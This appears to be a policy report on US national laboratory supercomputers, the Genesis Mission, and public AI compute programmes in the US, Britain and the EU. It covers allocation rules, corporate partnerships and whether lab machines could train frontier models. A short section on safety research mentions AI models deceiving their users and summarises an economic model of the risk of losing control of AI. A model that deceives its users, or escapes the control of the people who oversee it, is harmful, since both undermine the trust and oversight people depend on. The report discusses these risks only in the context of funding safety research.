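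Argonne has also worked with Nvidia and other companies on three smaller systems. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, Minerva and Tara are for inference (running trained models), and Janus is for training students and staff. Researchers can already use language models and scientific models on Argonne's computers through an online service. These projects are less ambitious than Solstice, but many scientists only need to use a model, and running one takes much less computing than training one.

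### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). DOE leads the mission, and more than a dozen federal agencies now take part. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science and a former head of research at IBM, directs it.

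The order required DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform, a single system meant to give scientists supercomputers, cloud computing, data and AI models. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and to build AI agents that form hypotheses, test them and automate parts of the work. DOE also had to identify laboratories where robots could carry out experiments planned by AI. The order's six priorities included biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Gil told FedScoop that DOE would unveil a first working version of the platform in 2026.

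Oak Ridge leads one part of this effort, the American Science Cloud, which connects computers, data and experimental equipment at different laboratories so that a scientist at one can find and use what another has. The laboratories keep control of their own research. Tourassi said Oak Ridge wanted to spare scientists from rebuilding things that already exist elsewhere, not to dictate how they work.

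DOE announced the Genesis Mission's first 278 research projects in July 2026. In October it added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total and averaging about $13 million, and six smaller ones. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297. (Since September, federal documents have used "super intelligence" for AI of any ability.) One of the larger awards goes to an MIT-led team that will combine AI with particle physics calculations, and another to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, to build a computer model of its experimental reactor.

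Companies were also involved in many of the smaller awards. DOE required large teams applying for the main $293 million funding round to have an industry partner, but only encouraged small teams to find one. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations.

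By July, DOE's Genesis Mission Consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). On 8 October the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed.

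This is a large sum for scientists who struggle to get computing time, but it isn't the same as $2.4 billion in cash. Credits can usually be spent only on the donor company's products, at prices the company sets. Providing a service usually costs the company less than the list price, especially when it has spare capacity. Researchers who build their software around one company's tools may also find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. Microsoft's separate $60 million contribution, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million for engineers and other help with using them, according to Burt.

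### Is it new money?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that the government was committing more than $5 billion to expand the mission. That figure does not show how much of the money is new, because an agency can commit money it already planned to spend on science.

Lockwood argues that the mission began without extra funding and that DOE relabelled existing work. In December 2025 the department presented $320 million of research funding as an investment in the mission. The package included $79 million for SciDAC, a supercomputing research programme that DOE started in 2001, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego that has run since the 1980s. Both long predate the mission, so Lockwood is clearly right about some of the money.

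A new label does no harm if the scientists would have received the same grants anyway. Lockwood makes a more serious claim about the $293 million round of March 2026. His understanding is that DOE took this money from the research budgets of its other programmes and then made their scientists compete to win it back. If so, a physicist whose work had nothing to do with AI would have lost a source of funding. The $293 million equals about 3.5 percent of what Congress gave DOE's science programmes in 2024, so a diversion would be noticeable but not ruinous.

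In a November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. He and Lockwood cannot both be right about the $293 million, and Lockwood did not cite a document for that part of his argument. The best test would be to compare each programme's grants for work outside the mission before and after the order. A fall in those grants while the total budget held steady would support Lockwood.

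The round also changed who could compete. Earlier applicants could include a company's letter of support, but Lockwood says this round required the company to make a legally binding commitment. The smaller awards lasted only six to nine months and were worth less than $1 million. DOE publicly invited volunteers to review applications, which Lockwood thought very unusual. He suspected that most of the usual reviewers were applicants themselves. A requirement for company partners favours research with commercial prospects and is hard to meet for someone studying, say, the origin of the universe.

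### OpenAI's models on Venado

The government also lets companies supply AI models for computers it controls. In January 2025 OpenAI announced it would put one of its models on Venado at Los Alamos. CSIS reports that Los Alamos uses OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to speed up national security research.

Most people use OpenAI's models over the internet, so their questions travel to the company's computers. Weapons scientists cannot do that, because their questions might be classified. Venado is on an isolated network, so the model's weights have to be stored inside it. The laboratory can then ask about secret work without sending anything to OpenAI, but OpenAI has to trust the laboratory to protect the weights, which are one of its most valuable products.

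This arrangement gives Los Alamos a much stronger model than it could easily have built. But its staff depend on OpenAI for each new version, which they must move onto the laboratory's classified system. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a classified copy can fall behind quickly. The laboratory can test how a model behaves, but its scientists cannot check what the model was trained on unless OpenAI shares more than the weights. That matters less when a model helps to write a simulation program, whose results the laboratory can compare with old nuclear tests, than when an officer has to act on its advice in minutes. According to CSIS, Sandia is developing AI for detecting threats and supporting decisions in nuclear command and control, where checking an answer would be much harder.

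### Genesis Science 1

Genesis Science 1 is a project to build an AI model for science. Arcee, an American start-up that makes open-weight models (models anyone can download), supplies the computing. The national laboratories contribute scientific problems, data and evaluation.

This division of work makes sense if computing is easier to find than good data. The laboratories have decades of experimental records, though many aren't ready for training a model, and their simulations can generate data that nobody else has. CSIS quotes David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, crediting much of his success to the quality of biology's databases. Few fields have databases as good, and the laboratories could help build them without owning more GPUs.

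The laboratories would have less control than if they trained the model on Frontier, however. The company that provides the computing can limit how long training lasts, and a start-up may run short of money or change its plans. The laboratories' two jobs, helping to build the model and evaluating it, also conflict. The evaluators need to keep some problems out of the training data, because the model may simply remember the answers to problems it was trained on. They also have a reason to hope for good scores on a model that their colleagues helped to build, so an evaluation by scientists with no part in the project would be more convincing.

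### Dependence and conflicts of interest

The laboratories have always depended on suppliers, and in the 1990s the weapons programme had to pay a weakened industry to build what it needed. AI companies now buy far more chips than DOE does, so the department has lost influence over chip design to them. Refusing to work with the companies would not bring that influence back.

DOE has some protection against dependence on a single company because it works with Nvidia at Argonne and AMD at Oak Ridge, and Intel supplied the chips for Aurora. Leasing can also be an advantage because AI chips age quickly, and a laboratory may be able to return a machine that it would otherwise own long after it was outdated. But a laboratory that owned its computer could keep it running cheaply for scientists who did not need the latest one.

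The conflicts of interest are harder to manage. AMD now supplies Oak Ridge's chips, has invested in one of its computers and uses that computer. AMD also invites researchers with funded projects to bring it their scientific models, and offers to help identify work that is ready for Lux and to build "success stories". It is not improper for a manufacturer to help its customers, and DOE chose the projects itself, but AMD has an obvious interest in promoting research that makes its chips look good.

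A sharper conflict could arise when Oak Ridge next seeks bids for a large machine. Its staff would judge bids from AMD's rivals while the laboratory was in business with AMD. Companies that doubt their chances may not bid, which would leave DOE with less choice and probably higher prices.

Open competition let outsiders check a deal, because rivals had submitted prices and a loser could file a formal protest. When DOE negotiates directly with one company, there may be no second offer to compare. DOE could restore some of that check by publishing what each side pays, how much time each receives and what happens when the agreement ends. Oak Ridge has done part of this by publishing the split for Lux, which has 4,000 GPUs, and there is no obvious reason DOE could not do the same for a machine with 100,000.

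### More partners, more ways in

CSIS warns that partnerships also give hackers more targets. An intruder who cannot get into a weapons laboratory might find the same data at a company or university with weaker security. When data is shared widely, one careless partner can expose everyone's data. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a China-linked hacking group that has used stolen API keys (codes that let one program use another's service) and compromised cloud accounts to take data from important organisations.

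The Genesis Mission has grown a lot since that warning. Any of the consortium's hundreds of members with access to laboratory data is a potential weak point, though most probably have little or no access. CSIS bases its argument on how hackers have behaved elsewhere and does not describe an actual theft from a laboratory through an AI partner. The SharePoint break-in at the NNSA makes the argument more persuasive.

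CSIS is also concerned about how the government might interpret an attack. If foreign hackers broke into a laboratory's unclassified network to steal a company's model weights, American officials might think they were seeking information about nuclear weapons and respond far more forcefully than they would to ordinary commercial theft. Fear of such a response might deter some attackers, but the response might also turn a theft into an international crisis. This is speculative, but hackers seldom reveal their motives, so officials would often have to guess.

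Government-funded scientists and paying companies share the same computer on Lux. Oak Ridge National Laboratory applies the same moderate security controls to Lux as to Frontier, and plans to add enhanced controls. But a company's unreleased AI model may be a more tempting target than most of the data on Frontier, and a paying customer may keep its model on Lux for years.

CSIS recommends that anyone who wants laboratory data through the American Science Cloud go through strict approval and identity checks, and that the most sensitive data stay inside the laboratories. Such checks would make the system slower and less convenient, though its main purpose is to let scientists find and combine data easily. DOE will have to decide which checks are worthwhile for each dataset.

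## Does the labs' way of sharing time suit public AI compute?

The leadership machines serve a small number of teams that already know how to use a supercomputer. Public AI programmes are meant to reach far more people, including some who have never used one. The United States, Britain and the European Union each run such a programme, and all three borrowed machines or methods from scientific supercomputing. Some have since changed the methods.

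### The National AI Research Resource

The American programme, NAIRR, started with a task force that Congress ordered. In January 2023 the task force proposed a national system that would cost $2.6 billion over six years and offer researchers computers, data and training through a single website. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the plan's aims as spurring innovation, diversifying the people who work on AI, increasing capacity and advancing trustworthy AI.

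The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, launched a far smaller pilot with other agencies in January 2024. The pilot pooled its members' resources, including six national supercomputers, two of them at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC, 2024). By September 2026 it had more than 25 private partners and had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the figure at about 900, counting educators as well as research teams. Bruch's figure works out to roughly 360 a year, compared with INCITE's 75 awards.

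In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, at the University of California, San Diego, to run a permanent operations centre with TACC. The centre will manage the website, coordinate the organisations that supply computers, and train and support users. It will receive $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, which is enough to pay for staff and services but not much computing.

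The computers have to come from other budgets. NSF put $20 million into Nexus, a new machine at Georgia Tech that will contribute to NAIRR. At least 90 percent of its time will go to researchers across the country chosen by peer review, according to Georgia Tech (2026). In August NSF also announced a $100 million programme for regional AI computing hubs, in partnership with states, universities, companies and philanthropists.

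NAIRR has had weaker legal backing than the leadership machines, which Congress provided for in the 2004 Act. In *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) complained that Congress had not fully authorised or funded it. The operations centre award gives NAIRR an organisation for five years but does not guarantee a supply of chips. Taufer and colleagues warned that buying chips only once would leave researchers with a lot of obsolete computing.

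### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain built its programme around new machines. The government put £250 million into Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Dawn, at Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, which would provide about 48 million GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) a year if they all ran continuously. Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In October 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, replaced Dawn with Zenith, a new AMD-based machine, in its access route for new users.

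*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an initial evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects from 43 universities and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government building projects. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing. The usage figures are stronger evidence than the survey or the estimated return, because the government commissioned both reports and people who receive free computing have good reason to speak well of it.

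In the first phase there was enough computing for everyone who wanted it. The evaluators now see signs that capacity is limiting demand, partly because the government has created other ways to get time on the machines. One is Sovereign AI, a state-backed venture fund that offers time to a few start-ups it considers strategically important.

Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated British demand for AI computing at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet about 15 percent of current demand, which would mean they supply at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year, about 100 times what Isambard-AI can produce. The two estimates probably measure different things, and neither is a reliable basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

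The machines also age quickly. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 list, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. The government has promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a minister told Parliament the government would invest up to £2 billion in public computing by then, including a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Such promises can be uncertain. The Labour government and its Conservative predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had ever set aside money for the Edinburgh machine.

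### The European Union's AI factories

EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers. A 2024 amendment to its founding law created AI Factories, which adapt public supercomputers for training AI and offer them to European users. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI Factories and 13 "Antennas", smaller national centres that connect their users to a factory elsewhere. Britain's Antenna, at the University of Edinburgh, works with HammerHAI, a German AI Factory that serves manufacturing, engineering and research, according to EPCC's *UK AI Factory Antenna represented at EuroHPC User Days 2026* (2026).

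The EU and the participating countries share the costs. EuroHPC has separate tracks for small, medium and large requests from companies, and aims to answer the small ones within days. The factories have a firmer legal basis than NAIRR because they are part of an EU regulation, although the EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027.

### A yearly contest in a fast field

Teams that applied to INCITE in June 2026 will wait seven and a half months to start work. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of task an AI model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled human, and it tests models mostly on software tasks. If the trend holds, this length will grow about fourfold while an INCITE applicant waits, and about fortyfold by the end of the project's year.

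The wait for computing time harms some kinds of AI research more than others. A well-made dataset of protein structures will still be useful in 2028, but if a team proposes to test how well the best models of June 2026 write scientific software, almost nobody will be using those models by the time it publishes. Researchers can apply for the laboratories' discretionary awards all year, but these awards are small.

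Britain's programme moves much faster:

| Competition | Size of award | Who judges proposals | Time from application or deadline to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE, on Frontier | Average of about 3 million GPU-hours in 2026 | Panels of outside scientists, then the facilities' managers | Seven and a half months |
| UK Gateway route | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | A member of the programme's staff, with a partial lottery | About one month |
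| UK AI Open Access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Other applicants, with a partial lottery | Just over five weeks at the earliest |

For the Gateway route, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a light review against three criteria. UKRI aims to award time every two weeks. Successful applicants must use it within three months and cannot postpone the start. They can ask once for 50 percent more if they have used over 90 percent of their allocation.

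Small requests would be expected to move quickly, so the Open Access call is better evidence of how fast time can be allocated. Its largest awards are almost half the size of INCITE's average on Frontier, though the two machines' GPUs differ. According to the government's *AI open access call* (2026), applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August. The organisers required every applicant to review up to five rival proposals, so they did not have to recruit a panel. They rejected the proposals of applicants who did not deliver their reviews on time.

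The British government can also pause users' access for a high-priority project or an urgent national need. INCITE keeps no time in reserve. Being able to pause access provides a reserve without leaving machines idle, but a research team may lose access mid-experiment, and UKRI promises only to give as much notice as possible.

### Many small runs

AI researchers often work by changing one thing in a model, training a small version, comparing the result and starting again. Each run may need a few GPUs for a few hours, and the researcher cannot plan the next one before seeing the result. INCITE's usual minimum, 20 percent of a machine, is nearly 7,900 GPUs on Frontier, more than Isambard-AI has in total.

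The Gateway allowance suits this work better. Ten thousand GPU-hours would keep four or five GPUs busy for three months, or 64 GPUs for just under a week. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes a 2025 competition for larger awards, of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, in which applicants were expected to have used a small award already. If they had not, UKRI treated their first month as a test and released the remaining hours only after they had shown that the project worked, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. INCITE asks for similar proof before it will consider a proposal, which is harder to provide for a team that has never had access to a large machine.

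Users are also becoming more varied. Technopolis searched five years of publications for references to AI and found that they grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 percent. Few historians have software that runs well on 2,000 nodes. According to Salmon, Technopolis also found that almost half of the computing users it surveyed relied on local or private clusters, while national facilities provided just under a third of academics' computing. Technopolis recruited many respondents through the national facilities, so the facilities' true share may be lower.

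Many researchers do not need to train a model. They want to send questions to one that is already running, perhaps thousands of times a day. Supercomputers normally run programs from a queue. A user submits a program, waits for free nodes and gives them up when the program ends or its time limit passes. A language-model service has to be ready whenever someone asks, so some chips will sit idle at night, which a centre that prides itself on keeping every node busy will see as waste.

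Some public providers have changed the kind of service they offer. The National Research Platform, which NSF funds and the University of California, San Diego helps to lead, offers GPUs through online notebooks and runs a language-model service (NJEdge, 2026). It also handles administration and cybersecurity for smaller colleges, which could seldom afford to do so themselves. Nexus combines an ordinary supercomputer with cloud services for long-running work. Argonne's online model service shows that a national laboratory can offer such services too, so the obstacle is the competitions for the biggest machines more than the laboratories themselves.

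Allocations also need to account for the type of chip. Bede, a computer shared by a group of universities in northern England, has several generations of GPUs. In August 2026, demand exceeded capacity on its newest nodes while its older ones had time to spare, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). A programme that counts all GPU-hours as equal can therefore appear to have spare capacity while its users wait for the chips they want.

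Some of INCITE's 2026 winners are exceptions to the small-run pattern because they are training large models for biology and materials, which takes thousands of GPUs at once. A public service that divided everything into Gateway-sized awards could not support them. Britain deals with this by offering awards of several sizes, including a middle route of up to 20,000 GPU-hours for small and medium-sized companies, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The Open Access budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, could support 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

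### Lotteries, rivals and companies

INCITE's managers have to choose among many good proposals based on small differences. UKRI has partly replaced such choices with a lottery. Reviewers' scores place each application in one of three tiers. The top tier gets time first, by lottery if there isn't enough for every application in it. Some middle-tier applications may then get time by lottery, and the bottom tier gets none.

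Drawing lots is quick, and it spares reviewers from having to rank the 70th-best proposal against the 80th, a distinction they can't really make. It also helps newcomers, because a team's reputation doesn't affect its chances within a tier. On the Gateway route, UKRI goes further by giving priority within the top tier to people who have never used its machines. However, strong teams can lose the draw, and UKRI does not automatically reconsider unsuccessful Gateway applications in the next round, so those teams have to apply again.

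Applicants who judge one another may mark down their rivals. UKRI divides applicants into pools with separate budgets and sends their proposals to reviewers in other pools, so a harsh score cannot improve the reviewer's own chances. Reviewers may still lack expertise, since a fusion scientist may end up reading a proposal about medical images, and a call with many first-time applicants will have many first-time reviewers. UKRI tried the method on a budget of 2 million GPU-hours before using it for the 8 million of the Open Access call, so it was presumably satisfied with the results.

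The British programme also treats companies differently from INCITE, which gives them free time if they publish their results. British law treats computing time as a subsidy, so UKRI limits how much of a project's cost it can cover, and the company has to fund the rest. On the Gateway route, computing time can make up at most 70 percent of the cost of a small company's industrial research and 50 percent of a large company's. For development work closer to a finished product, the limits fall to 45 and 25 percent.

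The British rule prevents a company from using public computing without spending anything of its own, and the American rule ensures that the public learns something. A programme could use both, but UKRI's approach means more paperwork, which a two-person start-up may find harder than writing the proposal.

### Do safety researchers get time?

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by detecting when a model deceives its users. NAIRR's stated goals include advancing interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), security and trust. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* lists safer AI among the objectives of Britain's programme.

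The British goal has had little visible effect on the largest awards. The Open Access call has six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A safety team could probably apply under AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms and software tools, but reviewers would score the project partly on how well it fitted the priorities. They also score how applicants handle ethical issues, which INCITE's questions for reviewers leave out. That criterion rewards careful conduct on any topic, so it gives safety projects no advantage.

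UKRI invites British safety researchers most clearly through its Gateway route, which offers at most 10,000 GPU-hours. UKRI's examples of suitable work include algorithms that resist attacks and clearly explain their decisions. But it also asks Gateway applicants how their project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities.

INCITE has no rule against safety research, but its preference for established teams would count against a new non-profit with three researchers and a good idea for testing models.

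With public computing alone, a safety researcher can study only models whose weights can be downloaded. Taufer and colleagues point out that independent evaluators of the big companies' models need access to the platforms those models run on, and that the companies have little incentive to provide it. NAIRR's private partners could help, although a company may be less generous to people whose job is to find faults in its products.

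A programme could reserve some of its time for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers a relevant economic model, although it covers a single AI company and no public machines. In the model, the company starts by giving 50 percent of its computing to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Each month carries some risk of losing control of AI, and the risk rises as models improve. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the risk from then on, so an hour of computing spent on it does more good early than late.

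In Gan's main scenario, the company takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Moving computing from customers to safety, especially in the early months, lowers that chance to 51 percent. Customers lose services equal to 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months. The 75 percent is an assumption, and when Gan starts from 25 percent instead, moving computing to safety lowers the chance to 14 percent.

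Gan's result on the value of early work is another reason for a public programme to avoid a seven-month wait. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows which kinds of safety research work best, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. NAIRR or UKRI could therefore reserve time before settling which safety methods are most promising.

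The comparison is limited because progress on safety in Gan's model depends only on the share of the company's computing that goes to it, whereas on a public machine the amount matters a great deal. Five percent of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, or 240 full Gateway awards. That could transform a small research field, but it would be tiny compared with the computing a leading AI company could devote to the same problems.

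Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Gan notes that safety work and capability work are hard to tell apart, and the results depend on separating them. If reviewers could settle what counts, a reserve could work like INCITE's early-career track, with the usual review and a separate final choice.

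### Who makes the rules

The people who use these machines have little control over how the programmes share out time on them. Garrido-Merchán makes this criticism of NAIRR, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Computing time is like a fishery in that what one person uses is no longer available to anyone else. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people will ruin any such shared resource unless someone owns it or the state controls it. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found communities that had managed theirs well for centuries under rules they made themselves.

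Ostrom identified eight features that such communities tend to share, including clear limits on who may use the resource and penalties that grow with the offence. Another is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. In Garrido-Merchán's view, NAIRR lacks this feature because officials decide who is eligible and who gets time. The EU's programme does better on another feature, organisation in layers, because national centres operate within a European body, but its users do not govern themselves either.

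Garrido-Merchán uses this to classify the programmes and calls the gap productive, so the paper does not show that user-run computing would work better. Supercomputer users also differ from the successful communities Ostrom studied, where the farmers who drew water from a canal usually helped to maintain it. Taxpayers pay for Isambard-AI, though most of them will never use it, and they have a claim to decide what it is for.

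The universities that share Bede both pay for it and govern it. When its funding ended in July 2026, six of the eight agreed to keep it running for another year. Manchester's share rose from an eighth to a sixth, and outsiders lost their allocation. The agreement may have kept the machine from closing, but it also narrowed the group that could use it, so a national programme that wants to reach people without computers of their own cannot copy it.

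The laboratories offer a more modest form of participation. Oak Ridge and NERSC have elected user committees that advise managers but do not choose projects. NAIRR is heading in a similar direction. NSF asked for a community-based organisation to run the operations centre and chose two university supercomputing centres, which plan a user forum and other ways to collect feedback.

UKRI's applicants have more power over individual awards, since they score one another's proposals, but UKRI and the government still write the criteria and make the final decision. Users could reasonably have a formal vote on practical rules, such as how long a job may run, how much time to set aside for interactive work or which chips to buy next. They are less suited to deciding who is eligible, because existing users gain nothing by admitting competitors. The Gateway route, for example, gives newcomers priority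 over the people who would be voting on it.

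## Could lab machines train a frontier model?

Oak Ridge's Frontier could in principle train a model as large as most that Anthropic released in 2026, but this would take the whole computer more than eight months. Solstice, Argonne's planned machine, could do it in about two weeks. But a developer also needs a great deal of computing before the final training run, and AI companies build new machines much faster than DOE does.

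### What one award buys

We can estimate how much training a machine can do by multiplying the number of GPUs by the seconds they run, the operations each can do per second, and the share of that speed the software achieves.

Developers do much of their training with 16-bit numbers. AMD lists a peak of 383 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the MI250X, the GPU in Frontier, which is eight times its 64-bit speed. No program reaches the peak, because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data, but 30 percent of it is a reasonable assumption for a large run.

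INCITE's average Frontier award for 2026, listed as 827,000 node-hours, therefore comes to:

827,000 node-hours × 4 GPUs × 3,600 seconds × 383 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The total implies a lower average award of 740,000 node-hours, which gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All 37 million node-hours that INCITE awarded on Frontier for 2026 give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Frontier ran only one training job, without interruption, it would need about 255 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

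An independent estimate supports this method. Lockwood calculated in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* that Frontier would need at least three to six months of uninterrupted work to train Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, which would take Frontier 97 days at 30 percent efficiency, at the short end of Lockwood's range.

Frontier might do worse than 30 percent because its designers did not build it to train large models. GPUs training a large model constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave them idle. According to Berrill and colleagues, the four GPUs in each Frontier node share a network connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA connects 72 of its newer Blackwell GPUs in one rack, with 1,800 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Parts also fail often on a machine this size, so the team has to save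 its progress regularly and restart after each failure. Lockwood notes that AI customers look for machines that can run a single job on the full system for weeks rather than hours.

### How large is a frontier run?

In 2024 it looked as if governments and universities would soon be unable to train a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and wrote that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of GPUs and 5 gigawatts of power, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Solstice would take more than 80 years to finish it. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

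Algorithms have improved, and training runs have grown more slowly than many outsiders believed. AI companies usually keep the size of their runs secret, but on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN pointed out on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

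The word "most" allows for larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10^26. He guessed that an even larger model, which he expects to begin training in January 2027, might need 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov is an outsider working from indirect evidence, and the same disclosure led him to lower some of his earlier estimates.

A laboratory that used 10^26 FLOP would also probably get a weaker model than Anthropic did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic does not publish all the methods behind that efficiency. A government team would have to hire people who know them, work them out itself or make up the difference with more computing.

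### What "2,200 exaflops" means

NVIDIA (2025) announced that Solstice and its smaller companion, Equinox, would together deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That figure and Frontier's measured speed of 1.353 exaflops describe different kinds of arithmetic, so their ratio of about 1,600 does not measure how much faster the new machines are. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned readers that Nvidia's figure needed interpretation.

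Frontier's figure is for 64-bit numbers on the Linpack test, while Nvidia's is a theoretical peak for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Nvidia's figure is equivalent to 20 petaflops for each of the 110,000 GPUs. It also assumes "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when two out of every four numbers are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as done, but the chip can skip few of them in most training.

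Lockwood lists the peak speed of one Blackwell GPU, without sparsity, as 10 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, 5 with 8-bit and 2.5 with 16-bit. At 16 bits, the two machines have a combined peak of 275 exaflops, about 18 times Frontier's 15. At 64 bits, their combined peak is about 4.4 exaflops according to Nvidia's specifications, only about twice Frontier's.

Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) listed rounding noise and limited accuracy among the problems with low precision. During training, small errors can build up over many thousands of steps. Some companies train largely with 8-bit numbers, and doing the same on Solstice would roughly double its useful speed.

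The table below assumes 16-bit precision, no sparsity and 30 percent efficiency for every machine. For Lux, it also assumes that halving the precision doubles the speed, as it does on Nvidia's chips.

| Machine | GPUs | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 39,424 | 8 months | 10 years |
| Lux | About 4,000 | 13 months | 16 years |
| Equinox (planned) | 10,000 | 5 months | 6 years |
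| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | 15 days | 8 months |

Solstice is the only one of these machines that could train a frontier model while its design was still current, but it would also be by far the most expensive. Lockwood puts the price of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at around $3 million. At that price, the nearly 1,400 racks Solstice would need would cost about $4.2 billion, seven times the price of Frontier. Solstice would draw 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*.

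DOE does not plan to pay for all this itself. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported in July that Argonne was still asking companies and universities for ideas about a 100,000-GPU centre that private investors would largely finance. The two-week estimate also assumes that the government could use every GPU, but DOE has not published its share of Solstice.

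### Before the final run

A finished model's FLOP count covers only the training that produced that model. Before that training starts, researchers test ideas about data, model design and training methods, mostly on smaller models. Many of the ideas fail, and some large runs go wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that final training runs accounted for only a minority of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

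Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how research depends on both people and computing, since researchers supply the ideas and need computing to find out which ones work. One formula he uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a laboratory with as much talent as a leading company would progress at about 35 percent of the company's speed with a tenth of its computing, and at about 13 percent with a hundredth. These figures are only illustrations because the exponents are assumptions.

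Training also matters after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. A laboratory that could do only the pretraining would have a much less useful model. Reinforcement learning would also require a large supply of practice tasks and a reliable way of marking the answers.

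### Company budgets and clusters

The final training run can be surprisingly cheap. Willison (2025) quoted a message in which Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though it expected later models to be much bigger. That sum is about the value of ten average INCITE awards.

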